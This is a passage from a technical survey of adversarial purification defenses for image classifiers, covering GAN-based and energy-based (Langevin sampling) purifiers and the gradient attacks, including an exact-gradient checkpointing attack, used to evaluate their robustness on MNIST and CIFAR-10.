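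They saw two advantages over ordinary adversarial training. The inner search covers a short code instead of a whole image, which should make the optimization easier. The search also finds weaknesses around images outside the training set. This addressed a problem they had seen on MNIST, where PGD training eventually reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stayed near 90% on the test images.

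They combined the two kinds of training, starting from a classifier that had undergone PGD training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They took one small gradient step on 50 pairs from the overpowered attack, ran five more epochs of PGD training, and repeated both steps about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into digits. Training on too many pairs could make the classifier overfit to artifacts of the generator and end up guessing at random.

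The table shows percent accuracy on MNIST test images under a 40-step PGD attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. All three classifiers were trained with a budget of 1.5.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

The improvement from 91.88% to 96.26% was a record for PGD attacks at that budget, according to Jalal and colleagues. The second row is harder to accept, because this classifier lost only 1 point when the budget grew by two thirds, while the others lost 14 and 22. Such a small loss is another of the warning signs, and running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 would not detect a gradient that gives the attacker no useful direction.

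*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows how this can happen on MNIST. It examines a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks that appeared very robust to ℓ2 attacks by PGD. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the network's first layer ignores small changes to them, so many of its units are inactive and have a gradient of exactly zero. As a result, the loss changes in steps rather than smoothly. Attacks that don't use gradients found adversarial examples where PGD had failed. Jalal and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks instead, and classifiers trained that way held up better in the 2019 tests. But the published evidence for the 96.26% comes from PGD alone, so it is a weaker upper bound than a figure from AutoAttack would be.

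The classifier trained this way works without a purifier. The generator supplies training data instead of cleaning inputs. Nie and colleagues describe later work that also uses generators this way, improving adversarial training with large numbers of generated images, and they report that diffusion models are the best source. In their tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one network from that work reached 65.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

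### A faster search and its tests

*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with Defense-GAN, tries to improve the search with a method called InvGAN. InvGAN trains an encoder to guess an image's latent code, then runs gradient descent once from that guess instead of many times from random codes.

The encoder trains only on generated images, without any photographs. The correct code z is known for each image G(z), and the encoder learns to return a code close to z whose image is close to G(z). A discriminator also pushes the reconstructions to look like ordinary generator outputs, because matching pixels alone makes them blurry. On CIFAR-10, a plain search from random codes had a lower squared error than InvGAN, but a classifier recognized only 44% of the search's reconstructions, compared with 59% of InvGAN's.

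The table below gives their accuracy figures in percent. FGSM targets only the classifier. In the attack they call reparameterization, the attacker replaces the search with the encoder, then changes the input image using the gradient through the encoder, generator and classifier.

| Dataset | Purifier | Clean | FGSM | Reparameterization | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 98 | 83 | 92 | 79 |
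| MNIST | InvGAN | 99 | 78 | 92 | 87 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Defense-GAN | 81 | 34 | 54 | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | InvGAN | 88 | 28 | 49 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defense-GAN | 44 | 43 | 44 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | InvGAN | 66 | 60 | 61 | – |
| CelebA | Defense-GAN | 89 | 88 | 89 | – |
| CelebA | InvGAN | 93 | 90 | 90 | – |

The CIFAR-10 rows show that requiring every output to come from a GAN lowers accuracy. On unmodified images, the classifier scored 95% without a purifier, 66% with InvGAN and 44% with Defense-GAN, so most of the accuracy loss occurs even without an attack. Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that Defense-GAN would work on this dataset.

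Lin and colleagues omit the BPDA results for both color datasets because, they explain, BPDA needed large, visible perturbations there. That suggests some robustness, but they don't report robust accuracy at 8/255, which would have settled the question.

The other figures also look too high. Lin and colleagues measured 79% accuracy for Defense-GAN under BPDA on MNIST, while the earlier attack had left it with 55%. On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM lowered accuracy far more than BPDA did, even though FGSM ignored the purifier. This may reflect a difference in budgets or a weak BPDA attack. Four months earlier, Jalal and colleagues had published a latent search with added noise that left Defense-GAN with 3% accuracy, but Lin and colleagues did not try it.

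Lin and colleagues did find one benefit of the purifier on MNIST. Attacks on the bare classifier mostly changed the background, but an attack on the whole system had to erase parts of the strokes. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) sets the goal of forcing attacks to change the digit itself, and considers MNIST solved only if a model reaches 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples begin to look as if they could belong to either class.

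### Larger generators

Nie and colleagues tested StyleGAN2 as a purifier on 512 high-resolution CelebA faces. It is a much stronger generator of faces, so a weak GAN can't explain poor results. They found the latent code in three ways. The first searches by optimization for 500 steps, like Defense-GAN, but measures perceptual similarity instead of squared error. The second uses an encoder alone, and the third starts the search from the encoder's guess. StyleGAN2 takes a separate code at each layer, so a search can match a face closely. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for two yes-or-no questions under BPDA+EOT with a budget of 16/255.

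| Method | Eyeglasses, clean | Eyeglasses, attacked | Smiling, clean | Smiling, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | 97.8 | 10.8 | 93.5 | 3.4 |
| Encoder, then optimization | 99.4 | 26.4 | 93.7 | 0.8 |
| Encoder alone | 94.0 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 40.4 |

Both methods that optimize the code keep clean accuracy high but lose nearly all of it under attack. A search that reproduces the photograph well also reproduces the perturbation, as happened on MNIST after 1,600 steps. It also keeps T(x) close to x, which is when identity BPDA works best.

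The encoder's 75% is therefore uncertain. Its reconstructions are less exact, so they may remove more of the perturbation, but they also make the identity a worse approximation of the true Jacobian. An encoder followed by a generator is differentiable, like MagNet's autoencoder, so an attacker could compute the exact gradient. Nie and colleagues used BPDA+EOT for all the older purifiers to keep the comparison uniform, so they did not test the encoder against this stronger attack.

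Work on latent codes has continued with newer generators, for example in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024). Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, drop the search and deliberately discard part of the code. They use StyleGAN2 and NVAE, a variational autoencoder with many layers of codes. In both models the early codes control the overall shape of an image and the later ones control detail. The purifier encodes the input into codes zᵢᵉ, draws new random codes zᵢˢ, and mixes them:

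zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · zᵢᵉ + αᵢ · zᵢˢ

In the simplest schedule, αᵢ rises in equal steps to 1. With 18 codes, the first stays 94% original and the last is completely new. A cleaned photograph of a car may have a different color or background, as long as it still shows the same type of car. The attacker then has to change the early codes, which describe large features, using only small changes to pixels.

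That would be difficult if the encoder were stable, but an encoder is itself a neural network, and Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that placing one in front of a classifier can make the combination easier to fool. Measuring how much this purifier helps therefore requires attacks that include the encoder. Serez and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the purifier and averaged gradients over up to 32 runs, which is the right approach for a random purifier built from differentiable networks.

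Their main tests used DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on 100 images for each of three tasks. On gender classification, all the purifiers performed similarly, and adversarial training with TRADES did much better. On recognizing 100 people and four types of car, an autoencoder trained specially for purification generally did best, with the new method close behind. On these two harder tasks, Serez and colleagues had to cap αᵢ at 0.7, because replacing more of any code by resampling lowered clean accuracy too far.

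## Langevin sampling with energy-based models

Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce. A purifier built on an energy-based model (EBM) uses a network that scores how likely any image is, instead of a generator. It starts from the image itself and uses the network to change it in many small random steps.

### Training the energy function

An EBM assigns an image x the probability

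p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

where Z is the normalizing constant. If one image's energy is 5 lower than another's, it is e⁵, or about 148, times more probable.

Training looks for network weights θ that make the training images as probable as possible, so it minimizes −log p(x) = U(x) + log Z. The second term looks impossible to differentiate, but its derivative is simply minus the average of ∇θU over images sampled from the model. The gradient of the loss is therefore

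E_data[∇θU(x)] − E_model[∇θU(x)]

Once the model's samples match the photographs, the two averages cancel and the weights stop changing.

Each step of Langevin dynamics moves the image by −(τ²/2)·∇U(x) and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. These two sizes have to match because a chain that moves by −a·∇U(x) and adds noise of standard deviation σ samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−(2a/σ²)·U(x)). Here a = τ²/2 and σ = τ, so 2a/σ² = 1 and the chain samples from p(x), provided that τ is small. If 2a/σ² were larger, the chain would concentrate on the images with the lowest energy.

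Starting every chain from random noise would take too many steps, so researchers usually keep a bank of earlier samples and continue from those, running a limited number of new steps for each training batch.

### An energy with two wells

A one-dimensional example shows how such a chain could clean an image without changing its class. Let an "image" be a single number x with energy

U(x) = 8(x² − 1)²

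This curve has two wells, with their lowest points at −1 and 1, and a hill of height 8 between them at 0. Suppose cats are in the right well and dogs in the left. The classifier is correct except that it labels numbers from 0.78 to 0.82 as dogs. An attacker moves a cat from 1 to 0.8.

With τ = 0.05, each Langevin step near the bottom of a well reduces the distance to the bottom by about 8%, while the noise keeps the chain spread over about 0.13 on either side. After 50 steps, the attacker's shift has shrunk from 0.2 to about 0.005, which is negligible beside the noise. But reaching the dogs takes about 330,000 steps on average, because the chain has to cross the hill by an unlikely series of upward steps.

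A region is called metastable if a chain explores it quickly but takes a very long time to leave. In this example, running a purifier for 1,500 steps would remove all trace of where in the well the chain started, but would change the class in fewer than one run in 100.

The purifier could still fail in two ways. First, about 4% of the chains end by chance between 0.78 and 0.82, where the classifier is wrong, so averaging many runs is more reliable than using one. Second, if a cat starts close to the hill, at 0.1, an attacker can move it to −0.1. The sampler will then usually carry it down into the dogs' well, so the attack succeeds.

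### Noise compared with the attack budget

Hill and colleagues, whose defense is the most thoroughly tested of this kind, use τ = 0.01 with color values from 0 to 1. On that scale, the usual budget of 8/255 is 0.031. If the energy gradient were zero, K steps would add noise with a standard deviation of τ√K to each color value. That is 0.032 after ten steps, about equal to the budget, and 0.39 after 1,500 steps, about 12 times the budget.

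This comparison overstates how effective ten steps are. An attack that changes every value by the full budget moves the image a distance of 1.74 in a direction chosen to fool the classifier. The noise has no preferred direction, so it typically moves the image only τ√K along that line, which is 0.032 after ten steps and 0.39 after 1,500.

Even in a long sampling run, the noise can't cancel the attack by itself. The energy gradient has to pull the image back toward natural images and keep the noise from obscuring its content.

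### IGEBM: a separate energy for each class

The first EBM defenses used about ten steps. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) introduced a model now known as IGEBM, whose energy depends on both the image and a class. To classify a CIFAR-10 image, it runs ten sampling steps from the image for each of the ten classes and picks the class with the lowest final energy. The sampling can't change any color value by more than 0.03.

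IGEBM had only 49.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell slowly as the attack budget grew, and above 13/255 it was more robust than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack was 20 steps of PGD on the energies, without the sampler. Du and Mordatch mention that PGD was less successful when it included the sampling steps, which suggests that the gradient through the sampler was misleading.

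### JEM: a classifier that is also an energy model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, combined an EBM with an accurate classifier. An ordinary classifier computes a logit f(x)[y] for each class y. If you add the same number to all ten logits, the class probabilities stay the same, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free. Their model, JEM, uses that level to define an energy:

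U(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

An image with high logits has low energy and is therefore probable. Training adds the EBM loss to the usual classification loss. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of that gap comes from removing the batch normalization layers, because the same network without them reached 93.6% with ordinary training.

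JEM's sampler doesn't follow Langevin dynamics faithfully. It moves by the full energy gradient (a = 1) and adds noise with a standard deviation of only σ = 0.01, so the factor 2a/σ² is 20,000 instead of 1. Its ten steps are therefore close to plain gradient descent on the energy. According to Grathwohl and colleagues, a correctly balanced sampler would need steps so large that the noise would overwhelm the gradient, and most researchers training large EBMs make the same compromise.

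They attacked JEM with PGD, using gradients through the sampling steps and averaging the predictions of five runs. On 300 images, JEM was more robust than an ordinary classifier even without sampling, and one or ten steps of sampling made it more robust still. At many perturbation budgets, it remained less robust than adversarial training. They also tried two attacks that don't use gradients, and both did worse than PGD. They took this as evidence that the sampler's gradients had not vanished.

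Training was difficult. The models regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more sampling steps.

### MALADE: keeping the chain in the right class

A year before these two models, Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, addressed the risk that sampling will carry an image into a neighboring class. Their purifier, MALADE, estimates the gradient with a denoising autoencoder r instead of an energy network. If r has learned to remove Gaussian noise of a small standard deviation σ, then

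r(x) − x ≈ σ² · ∇ₓ log p(x)

Since log p(x) equals −U(x) minus a constant, the autoencoder's correction points in the direction of lower energy.

This gradient does not account for classes, so Srinivasan and colleagues added a term based on the classifier's loss to the autoencoder's training. The correction then estimates the gradient of log p(x | y), the log-likelihood of image x given class y, averaged over the classes x might belong to. In one of their examples, plain sampling turned an attacked 6 into a 5, while the class-guided version restored the 6.

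The derivation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. They are inaccurate on adversarial examples, so the guidance is least reliable on the inputs the purifier is meant to clean.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, MALADE kept 94.2% accuracy against PGD, 84.7% against identity BPDA and 82.5% against BPDA+EOT. Identity BPDA lowered accuracy almost ten points further than PGD did, which suggests that MALADE's gradients were obfuscated. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD alone reduced accuracy to 0.5%. Putting MALADE in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier raised accuracy under PGD only from 32.9% to 33.9%.

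### Training a model for long runs

Hill and colleagues used 1,500 Langevin steps, and the main obstacle was getting an EBM whose samples stay realistic for that long. Samples from a trained EBM tend to look realistic after about 100 steps but become oversaturated after thousands, with extreme colors and unnatural shapes. Hill and colleagues call such EBMs non-convergent. These models are useless for long purification runs because a classifier can't label oversaturated images reliably.

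The bank of stored samples is a likely cause of this problem. A stored image may have gone through many thousands of steps, but most of those steps used earlier versions of the energy. Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, note that the faster the weights change, the further the bank departs from the distribution that the current energy defines. Training then compares photographs with the wrong samples and may never correct the low-energy regions that a long chain would eventually reach.

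Hill and colleagues found that convergence depended on the choice of optimizer. They first trained for 50,000 batches with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and helps the model quickly learn to produce realistic short-run samples. They then trained for 100,000 more with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate. In this second phase, the short-run samples barely changed, while the long-run samples gradually came to resemble them. When the researchers used Adam throughout and kept everything else the same, the model remained non-convergent.

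Crum and colleagues trained five more models of the same design to test whether better sampling during training would improve the defense. More broadly, they wanted to know whether quantum computers might one day do this sampling. They varied the number of Langevin steps per training batch from 50 to 200, and always purified with 1,500 steps and 150 runs. More training steps per batch led to higher accuracy on clean images, against PGD attacks on the bare classifier, and against BPDA+EOT attacks.

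They also extrapolated how many training steps it would take to completely undo PGD on the bare classifier. The estimates are 247 steps at a budget of 5/255, 655 at 7/255 and 553 at 8/255, which are too erratic to support a firm prediction.

### Ten steps and 1,500 steps

To compare the three EBM defenses, Hill and colleagues made adversarial images using PGD at 8/255 on each bare classifier, then cleaned them with ten or 1,500 Langevin steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The IGEBM and JEM figures at 1,500 steps are based on 1,000 images.

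| Model | Clean, no sampling | Attacked, no sampling | Clean, 10 steps | Attacked, 10 steps | Clean, 1,500 steps | Attacked, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 0.01 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| IGEBM | 47.1 | 32.2 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 48.7 | 37.5 |
| JEM | 92.8 | 9.3 | 90.9 | 12.6 | 75.5 | 23.8 |

With an ordinary classifier, ten steps do not help, but 1,500 steps recover most of the images. The attack does not account for the purifier, so the 78.9% result is weak evidence of robustness. It shows, however, that a long run can erase a perturbation that a short run leaves in place.

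Long runs help IGEBM and JEM much less. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the oversaturation that appears in long runs of both models. IGEBM's cap of 0.03 prevents oversaturation during purification, but it also limits how much of a perturbation the sampler can remove, no matter how many steps it takes.

This simple attack was at least as strong as the attacks in the original evaluations, which went through the whole sampler. In JEM's original evaluation, PGD beat gradient-free attacks, but that comparison could not show that PGD would do even better if it ignored the sampler.

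Grathwohl and colleagues had tried images made against JEM without sampling, and reported that most of them no longer fooled JEM after one or ten sampling steps. The two results probably differ because of the size of the perturbations. Hill and colleagues let PGD use the full perturbation budget, while Grathwohl and colleagues used an attack that looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier. Such a change puts the image just across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment restores the label.

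### The effect of the number of steps

Hill and colleagues also varied the number of steps K while attacking the purifier with BPDA+EOT on 1,000 test images. With 100 steps or fewer, their defense had almost no robustness. With more steps, accuracy under attack rose gradually and leveled off at around 2,000. They chose 1,500 because longer runs take more computation and make clean images harder to classify.

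The same experiment with the non-convergent model failed because accuracy on clean images was already poor by the time the chains were long enough to remove a perturbation. The researchers confirmed the difference with the FID score, which measures how much a set of images differs from real photographs. When they started the chains from photographs, the score stayed fairly low for the convergent model but rose quickly for the non-convergent one.

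### Averaging 150 runs

Hill and colleagues defend the classifier F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where f gives the logits and the expectation is an average over runs of T. They estimate F from 150 runs to assign the final label.

Suppose that on a borderline image the true class leads by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 across runs. A single run gives the wrong label 37% of the time. The average of 15 runs is wrong 10% of the time, and the average of 150 runs is wrong about once in 45,000 trials.

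This matters because an iterative attack tests the defense at every step. With 15 runs per test, the unmodified image in this example would almost certainly get a wrong label at least once in 50 tests. An evaluation that counted the first error as a success would credit the attacker with an error that happened by chance.

To avoid this, Hill and colleagues use 15 runs to compute each attack gradient. When those runs give a wrong label, they clean the image 150 more times and count the attack as successful only if the average over the larger set of runs also gives a wrong label.

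Averaging also improves clean accuracy. Using a retrained model of the same design, Du and colleagues measured 75.9% with one run and 84.5% with 50. But averaging does not help with an image that most runs mislabel, because it makes the wrong answer more consistent. It also gives the attacker a fixed target, which is the quantity that EOT estimates.

Langevin sampling takes a lot of computation. Running 1,500 steps on 100 images took 13 seconds on one GPU, even though the energy network is small, with fewer than 700,000 weights. At that speed, 150 runs for one image take about 20 seconds.

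### The adaptive attack

The main evaluation used BPDA+EOT on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with 50 attack steps, 15 runs per gradient and five random restarts. The purifier kept 54.9% accuracy. This table compares it with adversarially trained classifiers of the time, in percent at 8/255.

| Defense | Attack | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin purification, ordinary classifier | BPDA+EOT | 84.1 | 54.9 |
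| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | PGD | 84.9 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | PGD | 89.7 | 62.5 |

If the first row was accurate, this was the first purifier to make an ordinary classifier about as robust as adversarial training could. PixelDefend's accuracy under BPDA was 9%. The new purifier also did well on SVHN, with 92.2% clean and 67.6% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 51.7%.

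The purifier's robustness was also less specific to one kind of perturbation. Against ℓ2 attacks, it did better than the classifier trained with extra unlabeled images, and much better than Mądry and colleagues' classifier at medium and large budgets. Both classifiers had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, while the EBM had not been trained against any attacks.

However, the attacks in these rows differ in strength. PGD on an adversarially trained network uses that network's exact gradient. BPDA replaces the Jacobian of 1,500 Langevin steps with the identity, even though those steps can move an image much farther than the attack budget allows. The purifier's 54.9% is therefore a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than the figures below it.

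Hill and colleagues checked whether more computation would strengthen the attack. Most of the attack's successes came within 50 steps, and several hundred steps added only a few more. Using 20 to 30 runs per gradient instead of 15 made a small difference, and using more than that made almost none. These checks show that more computation would have helped BPDA+EOT very little, but an attack with a better gradient could still have found adversarial examples that it missed.

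### Forgetting as an explanation

Hill and colleagues offer two explanations for why their defense works. The first is that sampling erases the starting point. A chain that ran forever would produce samples from p(x) wherever it began, so no trace of the attack or the original picture would remain. They therefore rely on the intermediate stage shown in the two-well example, in which the chain has mixed within a metastable region but has not yet left it.

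This requires the metastable regions of the energy to line up with the classifier's classes, although the two networks are trained separately. The clean accuracy of 84.1% after 1,500 steps suggests that the regions and classes mostly do line up. The energies provide weaker support, because attacked images had only slightly higher energy than clean ones and so were not very unusual under the model.

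If the explanation is right, the robustness is real. Suppose f outputs class probabilities. Then for every class,

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ TV( T(x + δ), T(x) )

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images. If cleaning the attacked image and cleaning the original produce almost the same distribution, the prediction can hardly change. This holds against every attack within the budget, whether or not it uses gradients.

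BPDA+EOT changed the label of about 35% of the images that the defense classified correctly without an attack, so forgetting was incomplete. For those images, either the sampler preserved some of the perturbation or the attacker had pushed the image into the region of another class. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that, for any practical number of steps, their samples depend to some extent on the starting image.

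### Chaos as an explanation

The second explanation is that the sampler is chaotic, which refers to the exponential growth of tiny differences described earlier. Hill and colleagues measured it with the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

λ = lim (1/t) · log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| ) as t → ∞

where δ(t) is the difference at time t between two chains that start almost together and receive the same noise. Chaos means a positive λ. They multiplied the noise term by a factor η and computed λ for different values. At η = 1, the level they used for training and defense, λ was just above zero. Lower noise produced oversaturated images and higher noise produced grainy ones, so realistic images appeared only in a narrow range around η = 1.

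They argue that chaos protects the classifier because the sampler magnifies every small change in the perturbation. BPDA then has no informative gradient to follow, so it can't steadily increase the loss.

This is an argument that adversarial examples are hard to find, not that they don't exist. A defense that works this way has what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Hill and colleagues present this as a strength, whereas Athalye and colleagues had earlier treated it as a flaw in the evaluation.

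A chain also doesn't need to be chaotic to lose all trace of where it started. Chains in the two-well example do so even though two of them near the bottom of the same well, receiving the same noise, move about 8% closer together at every step, whereas chaotic chains would move apart.

Chaos does not guarantee robustness either. An attacker could move an image of a cat well into the region of dog images, and the sampler could then scramble it chaotically without leaving that region. The final image would be unpredictable, and a gradient through the chain might be useless, but nearly every run would still return a dog.

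The attacker targets F, the average over random chains. This average can change smoothly with the input even when each chain is chaotic. The attacker may need many chains to estimate the gradient of F, but that only slows the attack.

Another difficulty is that the original energy network, as Du and colleagues point out, uses Leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines joined at a corner. The second derivatives of the energy are therefore zero except at the corners, so the Jacobian of each Langevin step is the identity. Exact differentiation through this sampler gives the same gradient as identity BPDA.

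So the gradient that an attacker computes through the original network doesn't explode. The growth that Hill and colleagues measured would have to come from the corners, where the energy gradient jumps and two nearby chains can get different updates. Ordinary differentiation ignores those jumps, so it describes the sampler's behavior poorly. This is a shattered gradient, and it doesn't show whether adversarial examples exist.

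A better test requires an energy network with a smooth activation function. Du and colleagues trained one, and an attack using exact gradients through all 1,500 steps reduced its accuracy to 6.1%.

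## Exact gradients against the long-run Langevin defense

In May 2026, Mitch Hill, Yuan Du and HanQin Cai published the attack that reduced accuracy to 6.1%. Hill had also co-written the original defense. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification* (2025), had already introduced the method.

Hill and Du had also worked on a later version of the defense. *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) trained energy networks whose samples had to stay realistic for only about 2,000 steps, an easier requirement than staying realistic indefinitely. During training, each sample returning to the bank had a 5% chance of being replaced by a new image from a pretrained GAN. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this version had 79% clean and 56.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 2/255, it had 68.4% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy.

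These robustness figures, like the original defense's 54.9%, come from BPDA+EOT, which researchers had used mainly because the exact gradient needed too much memory.

### Gradient checkpointing

To differentiate a long computation, software normally stores the output of every layer until the backward pass. For this purifier, that means storing the output of every layer of the energy network at each of 1,500 steps. Du and colleagues tried this with a single CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB GPU and could not get past 150 steps.

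MEFA (Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attack) uses gradient checkpointing. The forward pass stores only the image xₖ and the noise zₖ at each step. The backward pass starts from g, the loss gradient at the cleaned image. It loads the last stored image and its noise, recomputes that step, and uses the step's Jacobian to update the gradient. Then it frees the memory and does the same for the step before. It reuses the stored noise because new noise would produce a different chain. The GPU holds only one step at a time, so its memory use doesn't grow with the chain's length, but recomputing every step roughly doubles the running time. The stored images and noise accumulate in the computer's main memory, but they take only about 37 MB per run.

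Du and colleagues checked the resulting gradients against ordinary backpropagation and found that they agreed to within about one part in a million.

### The results

All the experiments used the same 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The classifier, a Wide ResNet, labeled 95.1% of them correctly without a purifier. Each attack ran for 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 purification runs at every step. This required three million Langevin steps per image, and one experiment took four and a half days.

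For the main tests, they trained a new energy network with the same structure as the original but with a smooth activation function. The table shows percent accuracy at 8/255, with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 runs per image. The adaptive step size comes from APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

| Energy network | Gradient | Step size | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
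| Smooth | Exact | Fixed | 84.5 | 6.1 |
| Smooth | Exact | Adaptive | 85.7 | 6.1 |
| Smooth | Identity BPDA | Fixed | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Smooth | Identity BPDA | Adaptive | 84.5 | 55.1 |
| Original | Identity BPDA | Adaptive | 81.1 | 53.5 |

With a fixed step size, the defense labeled 431 of the 510 images correctly before the attack, 254 after BPDA and 31 after the attack with exact gradients. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 73.1% after BPDA and 41.8% after the attack with exact gradients. At 8/255, an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to zero, so this purifier adds at most 6 points, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy.

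The difference comes from the second derivatives of the energy. Differentiating one Langevin step gives the Jacobian

Jₖ = I − (τ²/2)·∇²U(xₖ)

where ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives. With τ = 0.01, the factor τ²/2 is only 0.00005, so each Jacobian is close to the identity. But the small differences accumulate. Suppose the energy curves upward in some direction with a second derivative of 100 along the whole chain. Each step then shrinks that part of the gradient by 0.5%, and 1,500 steps reduce it to about 0.05% of its original size. If the energy curves downward at the same rate, that part of the gradient becomes about 1,800 times larger. BPDA gives both directions the same weight, so it spends much of the budget on changes that the sampler will erase.

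Hill and colleagues had suspected that second derivatives obfuscated the gradient in earlier attacks on energy-based purifiers, but in this network those derivatives provided the information that BPDA lacked.

### Testing the finished images again

Du and colleagues separate the attack from the test to avoid counting chance errors as successes. The attack saves its final image, or the one with the highest loss if it uses an adaptive step size. The test then purifies the saved image 50 times and averages the classifier's outputs.

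In one plotted example, the first image to receive a wrong label had a much lower loss than the images from later steps. Its wrong label was therefore less stable, and more purification runs might have reversed it.

Saving the images also makes it practical to repeat the test, because testing a saved image takes 27 seconds, while running the whole evaluation again takes 13 minutes. To see how much chance affects a single run, Du and colleagues attacked a diffusion purifier on the same 60 images three times. Its robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58% with one run per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% with 50 runs per image.

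Using more runs can help either the defense or the attack. On the smooth network at 8/255, going from one run to 50 raised accuracy under BPDA from 44.1% to 49.8% but lowered it under exact gradients from 8.4% to 6.1%. This suggests that BPDA left many images near the decision boundary, where individual runs disagree, while the exact attack moved most images far enough that nearly every run misclassified them.

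The 50-run figure assumes that the defender averages 50 runs per image. If a system cleans an image only once per submission, an attacker can keep resubmitting it until the system mislabels it. An image that fools one run in five has an 89% chance of fooling at least one of ten runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues, who developed DiffHammer, an attack on diffusion purifiers, argue that testing each image once underestimates this risk.

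### Why the original network needs a different attack

The original energy network takes its design from *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019). It has five convolutional layers, with a Leaky ReLU after each of the first four. Leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, such as 0.05.

A convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. For a given image, every unit receives either a positive or a negative input. As long as none of these inputs changes sign, each Leaky ReLU also just multiplies by a constant, so the whole network reduces to

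U(x) = wᵀx + b

The values of w and b change when the image moves far enough to flip the sign of some unit's input. Between such changes, the gradient ∇U = w is constant and ∇²U = 0. The Jacobian of a Langevin step is then

Jₖ = I − (τ²/2)·0 = I

The product of 1,500 identity matrices is the identity, so Jᵀg = g, the gradient that identity BPDA uses. Checkpointing would therefore double the work of differentiating through the original network without improving the attack.

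The sampler itself may still be far from the identity. For example, suppose a single number x has the V-shaped energy U(x) = 10|x|, and τ = 0.1. Each step moves x toward zero by 0.05 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the average position is very close to zero whether the chain started at 0.1 or 0.2, so the derivative of the average with respect to the starting point is close to zero. But differentiating any single run gives 1, because the energy has a constant slope on each side of the corner.

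EOT does not fix this, since averaging many ones still gives one. EOT assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which can fail when a function jumps. Here, a tiny change in the starting point can move a step to the other side of the corner, where the energy pulls it in the opposite direction. The "exact" gradient of the original purifier is therefore exact for each run but is not the gradient of the averaged classifier that the attacker wants to fool.

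To avoid the problem, Du and colleagues replaced Leaky ReLU with

SoftLeakyReLU(x) = 0.51x + 0.49·√(x² + 0.01²) − 0.0049

Its slope rises smoothly from 0.02 for clearly negative inputs to 1 for clearly positive ones. The second derivative is 49 at zero and falls to about 0.05 by x = 0.1. The two functions look similar when plotted, but the smooth one gives the attacker usable second derivatives.

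Du and colleagues also suggest that Leaky ReLU makes gradients vanish, since five layers with a slope of 0.05 would shrink a gradient to 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003, of its size. This does not explain the difference between the two networks. Those slopes affect the size of ∇U, but when the derivative of ∇U is zero, the attacker's gradient passes through the sampler at full strength, whatever the size of ∇U. The smooth function also has a smaller slope than Leaky ReLU for negative inputs.

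### What the result says about the original defense

Du and colleagues describe their result as reducing the defense's accuracy from 54.9% to 6.08%, but those figures come from two different networks. The fair comparison is between 49.8% and 6.08%, both measured on the smooth network with a fixed step size. For the original network, the lowest accuracy they report is 53.5%, under BPDA. This is consistent with the earlier 54.9%, since a sample of 510 images has a standard error of about 2 points.

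The result on the smooth network is strong evidence against the principle behind the defense, which was that long-run Langevin sampling would remove the perturbation's effect while keeping the class. The exact attack changed at least 400 of the 431 correct labels, so for those images the perturbation still affected the outcome after 1,500 steps.

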